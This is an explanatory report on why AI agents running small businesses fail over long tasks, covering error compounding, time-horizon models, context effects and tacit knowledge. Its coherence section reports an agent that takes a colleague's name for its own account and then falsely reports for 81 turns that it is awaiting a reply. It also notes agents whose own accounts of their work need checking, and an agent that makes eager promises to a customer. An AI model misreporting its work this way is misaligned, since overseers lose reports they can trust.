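# Long-Horizon Planning and Tacit Knowledge in AI Agents That Run Businesses

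## The two gaps and how to tell them apart

Since early 2025, AI companies and researchers have put AI agents in charge of small businesses. An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as emailing a supplier or changing a price. A tool carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses again. Some of the businesses are simulated, while others have had real shelves and customers. The goal is usually broad, such as making a profit, and the agent may have to pursue it over weeks or months of business time.

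Backlund and Petersson (2025) noted in *Vending-Bench* that language models already outperformed most professional coders in competitive programming. Yet when they had models run a simulated vending machine, every model derailed in some attempts. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic let one of its Claude models manage a shop in the company's office, and later said it would not hire the agent. Why can a model that writes expert code still fail to run a small shop, and is that changing?

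One common explanation for why agents struggle to run businesses is that they lose track of what they are doing over long stretches of work. Another is that they lack knowledge that experienced people have but nobody wrote down. The two explanations predict different results. If losing track is the whole problem, better memory and more consistent models should fix it, and a shop in an unfamiliar town should be no harder to run than any other. If the problem is missing knowledge, even a perfectly consistent agent would keep making the same mistake every week.

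### What the agent has to work with

The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model. It consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory and the rules for what the model sees at each step. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent can finish more than the model does.

Every scaffold has to manage the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. In Vending-Bench, the loop passed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or a piece of one). The full history of the Project Vend shop would also have overflowed the window, so the agent had tools for keeping notes. The model can use anything older than the window only if it is in a note and the agent reads that note back. A larger window is therefore different from memory. Chen and colleagues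 point out that a system can have a huge window and still start every session with nothing from earlier ones.

Running a business is also an unusual test because it has no single correct result and no fixed end. Vending-Bench scores net worth, which has no ceiling. Nobody gives the agent a list of problems to solve, and a bad order in March may show up only as missing cash in April. A grader also can't rely on the agent's own account. When a flight-booking agent reports a booking, for example, Anthropic's engineers say to check whether the reservation exists in the database. For a shop, the equivalent is to check the bank balance and the stock on the shelf.

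### Planning, coherence and execution

"Losing the thread" covers failures of long-horizon planning, coherence and execution, which are worth distinguishing. Long-horizon planning means choosing actions now for their results many steps later, such as buying less stock this week because rent is due next week, and revising the plan as results arrive. Coherence means staying consistent with one's goals, facts and earlier decisions over a long run. Execution means carrying out a plan's steps without error, whoever made the plan.

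Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution alone by giving models a dictionary of words with numbers attached and telling them, turn by turn, which numbers to add to a running total. The models didn't have to plan or recall any facts, but their totals still went wrong as the number of turns grew. So an agent can have a sensible plan and all the knowledge it needs and still fail. If it meant to order 12 loaves and typed 120, someone looking only at the accounts couldn't tell that mistake from bad planning.

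*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to classify 6,967 mistakes from failed software-engineering and computer-use runs. Of these, 45.1% were mistakes in acting and 24.0% were mistakes in planning. But according to the paper, the most common mistakes are not necessarily the ones that cause a run to fail.

Coherence failures can look passive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

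### What "long" means

That run comprised 98 actions and lasted 22 minutes. Only two of the actions changed anything outside the agent. A run's length can be measured in at least three ways, which may give different answers: the number of steps, the working time a human would need, and the simulated or calendar time that passes in the business.

A Vending-Bench run can last hours in working time and months in simulated time. Backlund and Petersson capped each run at 2,000 messages. The one person who tried the task worked for five hours and got through about 67 simulated days, while the longest run by OpenAI's o3-mini covered 222 simulated days, or about seven months.

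Failure also inflates step counts. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* that an agent that takes fifty actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part has not done a long task. They count the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, which is eight for finding and buying wireless headphones under $200. This works for purchases, but it is hard to see how to apply it to running a shop, where nobody knows what the ideal manager would do.

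The best-known measure is the time horizon reported by METR, an organization that evaluates what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026) cautions that this is the amount of serial human labor the AI can replace at that success rate, not how long the AI can work on its own. Models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. A time horizon of several hours therefore doesn't show whether a model could mind a shop for a week.

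### Tacit knowledge, local knowledge and learning on the job

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people use but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". The economist David Autor later turned this remark into a thesis about automation. The standard example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle. Polanyi's *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) gives the rule that a rider who starts to tip must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Memorizing this rule does not enable a person to stay upright on a bicycle.

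Polanyi (1962) argues in *Tacit Knowing* that teaching a skill succeeds only because the pupil works out for himself something the teacher could not say. The fact that people teach skills therefore doesn't show that they can put them fully into words. Medical students read about symptoms in a textbook, but the reading is useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. In a shop, tacit knowledge likely includes sensing that a supplier will lower a price, or that a customer who complains politely is about to leave for good.

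Local knowledge consists of facts about one place, firm or customer that someone could write down but that the agent does not have. The classic source is Hayek's essay against central economic planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). It describes "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, who has surplus stock, or which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics lose such facts because they lump together things that differ in place and quality, so a planner has to leave some decisions to the "man on the spot". An agent that manages a café by email is in much the same position as Hayek's planner. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an office agent that is asked for a list of "churned" customers and counts everyone who has not logged in for 30 days, because it has never seen the firm's own definition. They classify this as a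 misunderstood instruction, but it could equally be called missing local knowledge.

Hayek also noted that people spend much of their working lives learning particular jobs after their theoretical training is over. On-the-job learning, which AI researchers often call continual learning, is lasting improvement from experience in one job. The agent in Project Vend had trouble with this. After a customer questioned its discounts, it announced that it would end the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

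The two gaps need different fixes. An agent that lacks local knowledge needs access to a source of it, such as a calendar, a customer database or a person to ask. Such sources do little for tacit knowledge, which on Polanyi's account comes from practice on real cases. For a model, that probably means training, and Anthropic has suggested rewarding sound business decisions during training as a longer-term option. Polanyi's argument doesn't rule this out, since the pupils he describes do acquire the skill, and a model trained on enough cases might too. To learn on the job, an agent needs a way to carry a lesson from one week to the next, and the lesson has to change what it does. Storing notes, as the Project Vend agent could, meets only the first of these needs.

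Ordinary benchmarks can hide the local gap completely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that both the people and the AI agents who attempt its tasks have much less context than professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs. A model can match the people in these tests and still be far behind an employee who has worked at a company for three years.

### One loss, five explanations

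Here is an invented example. An agent runs a café beside some council offices. On Thursday it orders 120 loaves for Monday, its usual number. Monday is a town holiday, the offices close, and the café throws 90 loaves away. The accounts show the same loss under each of these explanations:

| Explanation | What happened | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor planning | The agent had the holiday in view and did not connect it with the order. | With the date in front of it on a second try, it still orders 120. |
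| Forgotten note | A customer mentioned the holiday last week. The agent wrote it down and never looked again. | The fact appears in the log before the order. With a reminder, the agent orders 30. |
| Missing local knowledge | No message, note or tool result mentioned the holiday. | The log contains nothing about it. Once someone supplies the fact, the agent orders 30. |
| Bad tool | The agent asked for 30 loaves and the ordering tool sent 120. | The agent's request and the supplier's invoice disagree. |
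| Eagerness to please | A regular begged the café never to run out, and the agent promised. | On a second try without that message, the order drops. |

Tacit knowledge has no row because it is the hardest to identify. The best evidence would be an experienced manager consistently ordering better than an agent that sees the same facts. The case where the town's website listed the holiday and the agent had a search tool is ambiguous. The agent could have found the fact, but it may have lacked the experience to know that it should check before its first big order in a new town. The test of on-the-job learning is whether the agent accounts for the next holiday when it orders.

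Reading the log is the easiest of these checks, and it can reveal a lot. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that in 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. That pattern fits losing track of information better than lacking it. But a language model annotated the runs, and most of them involved general research questions, which hardly require knowledge of a particular firm or street. The percentages could be quite different for agents running cafés.

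They also found that failures belonging in the bad-tool row can be mistaken for an agent's mistakes. In 26 of 58 runs from one dataset, a content filter at the model's provider shut down the coordinating agent, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators mostly blamed one of the other agents.

Real failures will often fit several rows at once. Wang, Bai and colleagues let their failure categories overlap because a planning error may stem from a forgotten constraint. According to *Locating Hidden Failures*, about 43% of failed runs have no single turning point. The reruns in the table are also much easier in a simulation than in a real café, where nobody can return to an earlier day and try again. Anthropic suspected its scaffolding, its search tools, the agent's memory and the model's training as a helpful assistant, but one month in one shop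 was not enough to separate their effects.

### What would count as a gap closing

Higher average results are the sign people usually report and the easiest to misread. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 across five runs, well above the single human's $844, but its worst run ended at $476, less than the $500 it started with. An owner has only one shop, so fewer disastrous runs is a separate and arguably more important sign. Backlund and Petersson would call the test solved when models reach high net worth with low variance between runs.

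The third sign is that people have to rescue the agent less often. A shop can show a profit because staff quietly cancel bad orders and talk the agent out of bad ideas, so interpreting the profit requires a count of those interventions and some estimate of what they cost.

The fourth is success in places the agent was not tuned for. Builders patch the faults they notice. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks early as its context limit approached, so engineers changed the scaffold to reset the context. It adds that scaffolds are built on assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models improve. A patch can raise the average, prevent disasters and save the staff work in the one shop where somebody saw the problem, even if it helps nowhere else. Adding the town's holidays to the invented café's calendar would prevent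 that particular loss. It would be little evidence of a smaller knowledge gap unless the same agent, in a town nobody had prepared it for, asked about holidays before placing its first large order.

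## Why longer tasks fail more often: theory and controlled tests

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of getting each step of a task right, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability p^n. At 99% per step, the agent finishes 10 steps about 90% of the time, 69 steps about half the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues calculate that a model with accuracy p on each step can handle a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its success rate falls to s. The success rate falls to 50% at 69 steps for a model with 99% accuracy, and at 693 steps for one with 99.9%. These two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, so Sinha and colleagues think benchmarks made of short tasks can give a false impression that progress is slowing.

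### What repair changes

If an agent with 99% accuracy per step notices and fully repairs 90% of its errors, it leaves a lasting error in only one step out of 1,000, and the 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. In general, if the agent repairs a share r of its errors, the chance that a step leaves no lasting error is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r), which replaces p in the formula.

| Accuracy per step | Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps |
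| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | none | 37% |
| 99.5% | none | 61% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | none | 0.6% |
| 95% | 90% | 61% |

The agent in the bottom row makes five times as many errors as the one in the top row but still succeeds more often. Error correction can therefore matter more than raw accuracy. It may also be easier to add, since a scaffold can compare every order with last month's without changing the model.

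The formula overstates the benefit of repair because it assumes that repairs are complete and take no extra work. In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, agents responded to a suspected problem in 34, and none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the trouble, so the same loop came back in another form. These runs can't be used to estimate what share of errors agents repair, because the sample includes only failures, and a run in which the agent fixed every error would probably have succeeded. They do show that noticing a problem and repairing it are separate abilities.

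### The half-life model

Real tasks rarely come with an agreed number of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured a task's length by the time a human would need. He used METR's measurements of how long people took on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related technical work. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time.

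If an agent's risk of failing stays constant throughout a task, the agent has a half-life, as radioactive atoms do. This half-life is its 50% time horizon, T50. The chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T50), so doubling the length squares the chance. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. Solving 2^(−t/T50) = 0.8 for t gives an 80% horizon of T50 × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32 × T50. As a check, three stretches of that length total about T50, and the chance of completing all three is 0.8^3, or about 51%. The 99% horizon would be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon.

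Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put models' 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of their 50% horizons, so the ratios tended to fall below 0.32.

Claude Opus 4.5's results were much further from what a constant failure rate would predict. METR's older figures put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, which is 0.09 times the 50% horizon. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

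One possible explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that gets past the early stages has usually understood what the task requires. Another is that some tasks may be much harder per minute of human time than others. Ord had warned in a footnote that mixing such tasks would make the risk appear to fall even if it were constant within each task.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 20 hours on the other 60%. It would succeed on about 80% of tasks lasting 27 minutes and 51% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes. These rates nearly match both of METR's figures, even though the risk of failure per minute stays constant within each task. Agents may be very unreliable at some kinds of work and very reliable at others. For someone hiring an agent to run a shop,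 the kind of work involved would then matter more than how long it takes.

### Does the risk fall or rise during a task?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the risk of failure falls over the course of a task if the parameter k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. A human with the same 50% horizon as an AI agent would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

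A Weibull curve didn't fully explain Opus 4.5's results either. Under this curve, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.32^(1/k). With k at 0.6, the ratio is 0.15, which would put the model's 80% horizon at about 44 minutes. Matching the reported 27 minutes would take a k of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for the other agents. Ord was puzzled, and suggested there might be too little data on any single model.

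He also pointed out that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, yet the Weibull's 99% horizon is only one-twentieth as long. So nobody knows how long a task these agents can complete with 99% reliability, the sort a business would want for paying its suppliers.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that curves of this kind could never have shown a falling risk, because the same curve fits a falling, constant or rising risk, depending on how much the tasks differ. He proposes looking at repeated runs of the same task instead. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed exactly as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the risk rises, the two short runs should both succeed more often than the one long run.

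In METR's older data, this comparison pointed to a rising risk for all five of the strongest models, including Opus 4.5. The newer data are less clear. Of the five strong models that Zhao could test most carefully, three showed a rising risk, but when he kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people, none of ten models did. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short task that keeps going. If it isn't, the result may only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time. Zhao concludes that settling the question requires testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

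### Testing execution alone

In the basic version of a controlled test by Sinha and colleagues, models added one number per turn to a running total, without reasoning first. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, so they could do a single step. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this group, Qwen3-32B, was getting the whole sequence right less than half the time. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, its chance of getting the whole sequence right would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

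Larger models lasted longer before failing. This is somewhat surprising, since people usually credit size with giving a model more knowledge, and here every model was given all the knowledge it needed.

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, which p^n doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the history shown to the model so that a chosen share of its earlier answers were wrong. At turn 100, models were most accurate after a history with no errors, and their accuracy dropped as the share of wrong answers rose, so the length of the history alone doesn't explain the decline. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They argue that because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, a history full of errors makes further errors more likely.

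Even models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got worse when the history contained mistakes, though they stayed almost perfect for 100 turns when it didn't. But versions of Qwen3 trained through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed to add more than six numbers at once without reasoning, despite having hundreds of billions of parameters or more. GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176 while staying at least 80% accurate, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between these 2025 models was so wide that a general statement about what "AI" can execute would have been misleading even then.

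Telling models to check their own work helped less than the repair formula might suggest. At each turn, Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify the previous total and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models improved at first, then ran out of context sooner because the checks used so much of it. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved. A check only helps if it is more reliable than the work it is checking, and these models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

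Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks, and found similar patterns in roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures. Classifying them took a lot of judgment, since an agent that keeps searching a web shop with bad queries may be copying its earlier behavior or may just have no better idea.

### Longer histories and irrelevant text

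Models also tend to get worse as their context grows, regardless of how well they have done so far. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) lists earlier findings that accuracy depends on where the relevant fact sits in a long text, that irrelevant sentences reduce accuracy, and that length alone can reduce it, even when the extra text is blank space. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) cites work in which many models fell below half of their short-text score by about 32,000 tokens.

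In Serval's own experiment, extra text disrupted one part of a task much more than another. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, 400 records to process one at a time. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers, and say whether it had seen the record's code before. The counter never went wrong in 8,000 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, while the additions suffered much less, if at all. A list of the codes already seen, which was relevant to the code check, also broke the counter in every run.

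Serval raised the counter by 10 partway through each of 20 runs, and the model kept counting from the wrong number every time. Repeating the true value before each later message corrected the count within two steps. A shop agent that updates its stock figure from its own last message could carry a mistake forward in the same way, so the scaffold should probably read the figure from a stock database each time.

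The evidence conflicts on whether agents do better when they see less of their history. Sinha and colleagues found that showing a model only its most recent turns reduced self-conditioning. But Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, shortened the history of nine models and found that their success then fell faster as tasks grew longer. The results may differ because keeping a running total requires only the latest total, while Mittal's tasks included tracking several account balances at once. Mittal concludes that the decline is caused by the number of steps, not the length of the context. That goes too far, because the shortened histories could have left out information the models needed. Still, his results are a reason not to cut an agent's history just to save money.

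Mittal tested mostly small or old models, but one of his results shows how a short test can mislead. Agents had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each one to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with 16.

### Follow-ups on longer tasks and newer models

Pai and Xian tested a much longer chain, in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b made 196 tool calls to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from call to call, and a single error made the answer wrong. With one provider, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those answers (62%) were correct. Under p^n, that corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs produced no answer, including some development runs that the researchers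 aborted. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20%.

Success depended most on whether the scaffold kept the model's earlier reasoning in its context, and it collapsed when that reasoning was removed. Moving the same words into the model's visible messages didn't help, and the model usually failed within the first 24 calls. In the running-total test, by contrast, the reasoning models did fine without their earlier reasoning, and Sinha and colleagues suspected that removing it had protected those models from their own mistakes. Whether keeping old reasoning helps seems to depend on the model and its training.

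More recent models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D worlds in which one event must trigger the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth as high at 13 stages as it did on short sequences. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did about the same with the company's Claude Code scaffold. Astra's scores fell least in OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold, so part of the decline was not due to the model. Worlds with more stages may also be harder in other ways, a problem the running-total test avoids. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tested 15 frontier models on 77 command-line tasks, concludes that a large part of the difficulty is sustaining work and turning partial solutions into finished ones.

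*LongDS-Bench* (2026) examines what goes wrong in long data-analysis sessions. Failures to remember or manage earlier results, together with errors inherited from earlier turns, made up 52% of GPT-5.4's wrong turns and a larger share for other models. In the most common type of error, the model did everything right in the current turn but started from a wrong earlier result. Such errors are harder to repair because checking only the current step would find nothing wrong. An AI labeled the errors, though human auditors mostly agreed with its labels.

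### What these models leave out of business

p^n can understate a business agent's chance of success because it treats any error as failure. A shop can survive a wrong order, and a manager who makes a mistake every day may still turn a profit. The formula also counts every step equally. An agent with $1,000 can easily absorb one bad $10 purchase in 100, but one bad $1,000 purchase could bankrupt it.

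Running a business is also harder than the tests suggest, partly because feedback often comes late. A café agent might price a sandwich below what it costs to make. Sales rise and customers are pleased, and the loss becomes visible only when the agent compares its bank balance with its forecast. By then it may have ordered more bread because sales were up. In the repair formula, r would be close to zero for the weeks before that comparison, even if the agent were careful, because nothing had yet looked wrong. METR's original paper, which tested models from 2025 and earlier, also found that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information.

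Repair also works only if the agent can undo the damage. Money spent on the wrong stock may be gone even if the agent notices a minute later. Hardly any of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied involved an action affecting a shared or outside system, so their study provides little evidence about irreversible damage. The usual software remedy is to restore the agent to a saved earlier state, but that doesn't recover the money. The same researchers cite work showing that a restored agent can repeat actions it had already completed, including payments.

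In the running-total test, the plan is correct and never changes, so a model that follows it perfectly gets full marks. But an agent running a shop would keep making mistakes if it followed its old plan after a supplier doubled its prices. Wang, Bai and colleagues examined over 3,100 runs across several domains and found that as tasks grew longer, planning errors (especially in breaking a task into parts) and forgetting became the main bottlenecks. Better execution would not fix a bad breakdown of the task, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their test is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

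The researchers also acknowledge that steps in real tasks, such as choosing a flight, can require tacit knowledge. Their test does not require it, so GPT-5's 2,176 correct additions are no evidence that it would know how to price a product.

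## Knowledge that is not written down: theory and trials with workers

Someone writing an ordinary computer program has to spell out every step. Payroll was easy to automate because a clerk can explain exactly how to work out the deductions from a salary. A shopkeeper cannot explain as precisely how she knows that a customer is about to leave without buying.

Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, used the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the problem that people can do many tasks they can't describe well enough to program. Autor thought the paradox accounted for much of the history of computerization over the previous fifty years.

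Machine learning offers a way around the paradox by using examples instead of a description. A spam filter can learn from thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. Training adjusts the filter until its answers mostly match theirs, and nobody has to explain what makes an email look like spam. Autor noted that computer scientists were already building machines that infer rules people apply but don't understand. He still considered the obstacles immense for work that requires adaptability, common sense and creativity.

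Language models take the same approach much further by learning from an enormous amount of text. They can write a tactful complaint to a supplier, though nobody has written down the complete rules of tact. So a model can learn a tacit skill if the examples it learns from contain enough evidence of that skill.

### What written examples leave out

People write down little of their physical skill. A barista who judges the temperature of milk by the sound of the steam has probably never written about it, and a written description couldn't reproduce the sound. An agent managing a café can hire her, but it may still misjudge how many drinks she can make in an hour.

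The habits of a single firm are mostly missing from internet text too. A model can learn from it how bakeries usually handle late orders, but not that one bakery accepts changes until noon if a café phones instead of emailing.

Documents also tend to record decisions without the reasons for them. OpenAI found this when it examined flaws in coding benchmarks built from open-source projects. The original contributors often had long discussions with the maintainers, who run a project and decide which changes to accept. As a result, the problem description, final code and tests did not always match. A model given only the description has to guess what the contributors and maintainers decided.

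Feedback on what failed may be the most serious gap for an agent running a business. Cafés publish their menus but rarely publish which dishes lost money. A model trained on ten thousand menus could write another that looks right and still be poor at predicting which dishes would be profitable.

### The dispute over on-the-job learning

New employees lack much of this knowledge too, and they pick it up by doing the job. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that language models can't do this, and that this is a fundamental reason why companies struggle to get humanlike work out of them. By his own estimate, he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build tools that would tidy transcripts, pick out clips to post and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten on these short tasks, in which both the input and the output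 are text, but they didn't get better with use. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked, while all he could do to improve a model's work was rewrite the prompt.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. Nobody would learn to play by reading the notes, however good they became.

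He also explained why he expected the usual remedies to fall short. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, can improve a model after its initial training, but somebody would have to build a separate practice environment for each small part of an editor's job. Summaries of earlier sessions lose too much information. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often reversed an improvement he had made with it because the summary left out the reason for the change.

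Patel guessed that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have gone away. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that even if progress stopped, people should expect white-collar work to be automated within five years, because data on its tasks is easy to collect. Patel replied that the models might do many subtasks fairly well and still be unable to work as employees.

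One reply is that models already learn within the context window, and Patel's own experience partly supports it. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few suggestions were bad, but it could start giving good ones after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result. Although that improvement disappeared when the session ended, a scaffold could save the rewritten paragraph and show it to the model next time. The saxophone comparison is therefore less convincing for office work, because a good paragraph, unlike the right lip pressure, can be saved in a note. Patel's worry about notes applies more where less of the experience exists as text, which is why he expected summaries to work better in software engineering than elsewhere. Memory tools that keep such notes have since become a common remedy.

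Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defended further training in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. His best guess was that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and he saw no reason why reinforcement learning couldn't work the same way. Models judged their own work less reliably than people did and learned less from each experience, but he thought both were differences of degree that were already shrinking. For Patel's podcast tasks, he suspected that simple fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) with a little reinforcement learning would be enough, and that no company had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. He thought problems other than learning held models back on most useful tasks. Coding agents in mid-2025, for example, more often failed because they were confused or bad at acting as agents.

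Learning little from each experience is a bigger handicap in a shop than in a podcast studio. A model that needs hundreds of examples can get them from old podcast transcripts, but a shop has only one Christmas a year. A company could pool the experience of many shops, and Patel expects that copies of a model will eventually combine what they learn. Pooling should help with skills that all shops need, such as negotiating, but it would help much less with learning facts about one street.

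The two sides disagreed less than the argument suggests. Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful and was also skeptical that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Someone who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied with even odds by the end of 2028. In that scenario, companies retrain their models on real work every week and later every day. The earlier date depends on AI first becoming better than people at coding and then speeding up AI research, including research on learning.

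Patel rejected that step in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He found it very implausible that an automated researcher without the basic learning abilities of a child would solve a problem that had defeated people for decades. AI companies were also training models in particular skills, such as making slides, and he took this as a sign that they expected models to remain poor at learning on the job. That is weak evidence, since a company might train models in a profitable skill today even if it expected a better method in two years.

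By then, Patel's forecast had become more gradual. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress, but that matching people might take another five to ten years. Both sides therefore entered 2026 expecting partial versions to come first. They disagreed mostly about how long the rest would take and whether automated research would speed it up.

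Patel's description of the problem fits METR's caution that agents in its tests have much less context than professionals in their own jobs. It remains unclear whether a newcomer needs six months of practice or a good briefing, but studies of people working with AI offer some evidence.

### Customer support: copying the best staff

The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant, which had learned from past conversations and suggested replies while staff dealt with customers. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with those still waiting. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the main result as about 14% more issues resolved per hour.

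*Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review that covers the study, reports that it involved 5,179 support workers and that the assistant helped newer and less skilled people most, while doing little for the most skilled or experienced. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that less skilled workers also began to communicate more like highly skilled ones.

This would be expected if the assistant had learned some of what the best staff do and passed it on. Its suggestions would then help novices a lot but mostly show experts what they were about to write anyway. Learning from conversations also fits Autor's description of how machines get around Polanyi's paradox, because the best staff don't have to explain their methods.

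But we can't tell from the numbers how much of the gain came from tacit skill. The assistant also brought up relevant information, which may have saved novices from searching for answers to technical questions. That would be local knowledge, which a good manual could have supplied. The change in how novices wrote to customers is better evidence that tacit skill spread, because people don't usually learn to be reassuring from a manual.

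In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, AI improved the interactions but not how well problems got resolved, and it disrupted the work of the top performers. Perhaps a model copies an expert's manner more easily than an expert's ability to solve problems. Or many of the problems may have depended on things like refund rules or late deliveries, which better wording can't change.

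Both studies also tested an assistant that made suggestions to a person, who could ignore the bad ones. When an agent runs a café, nobody can overrule its bad decisions unless the owner steps in. Support work creates an unusually good record, with thousands of similar conversations and a fairly quick sign of whether each one worked. A new café has no such record, and its supplier may have agreed to a discount by phone.

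### Experienced developers and what their projects don't document

If AI helps novices most, it should help least where people know their work extremely well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial, run by METR, that tested this with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions.

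The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Fixing the tasks before the coin flip meant a developer couldn't look more productive just by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

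Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that, according to the developers, AI made poor use of important tacit knowledge or context. Another was the developers' familiarity with the code, since AI slowed them down more on issues they knew better. The other three were overoptimism about AI, the size and complexity of the projects, and unreliable output, as developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers describe this analysis as speculative because the trial was too small to test each explanation properly.

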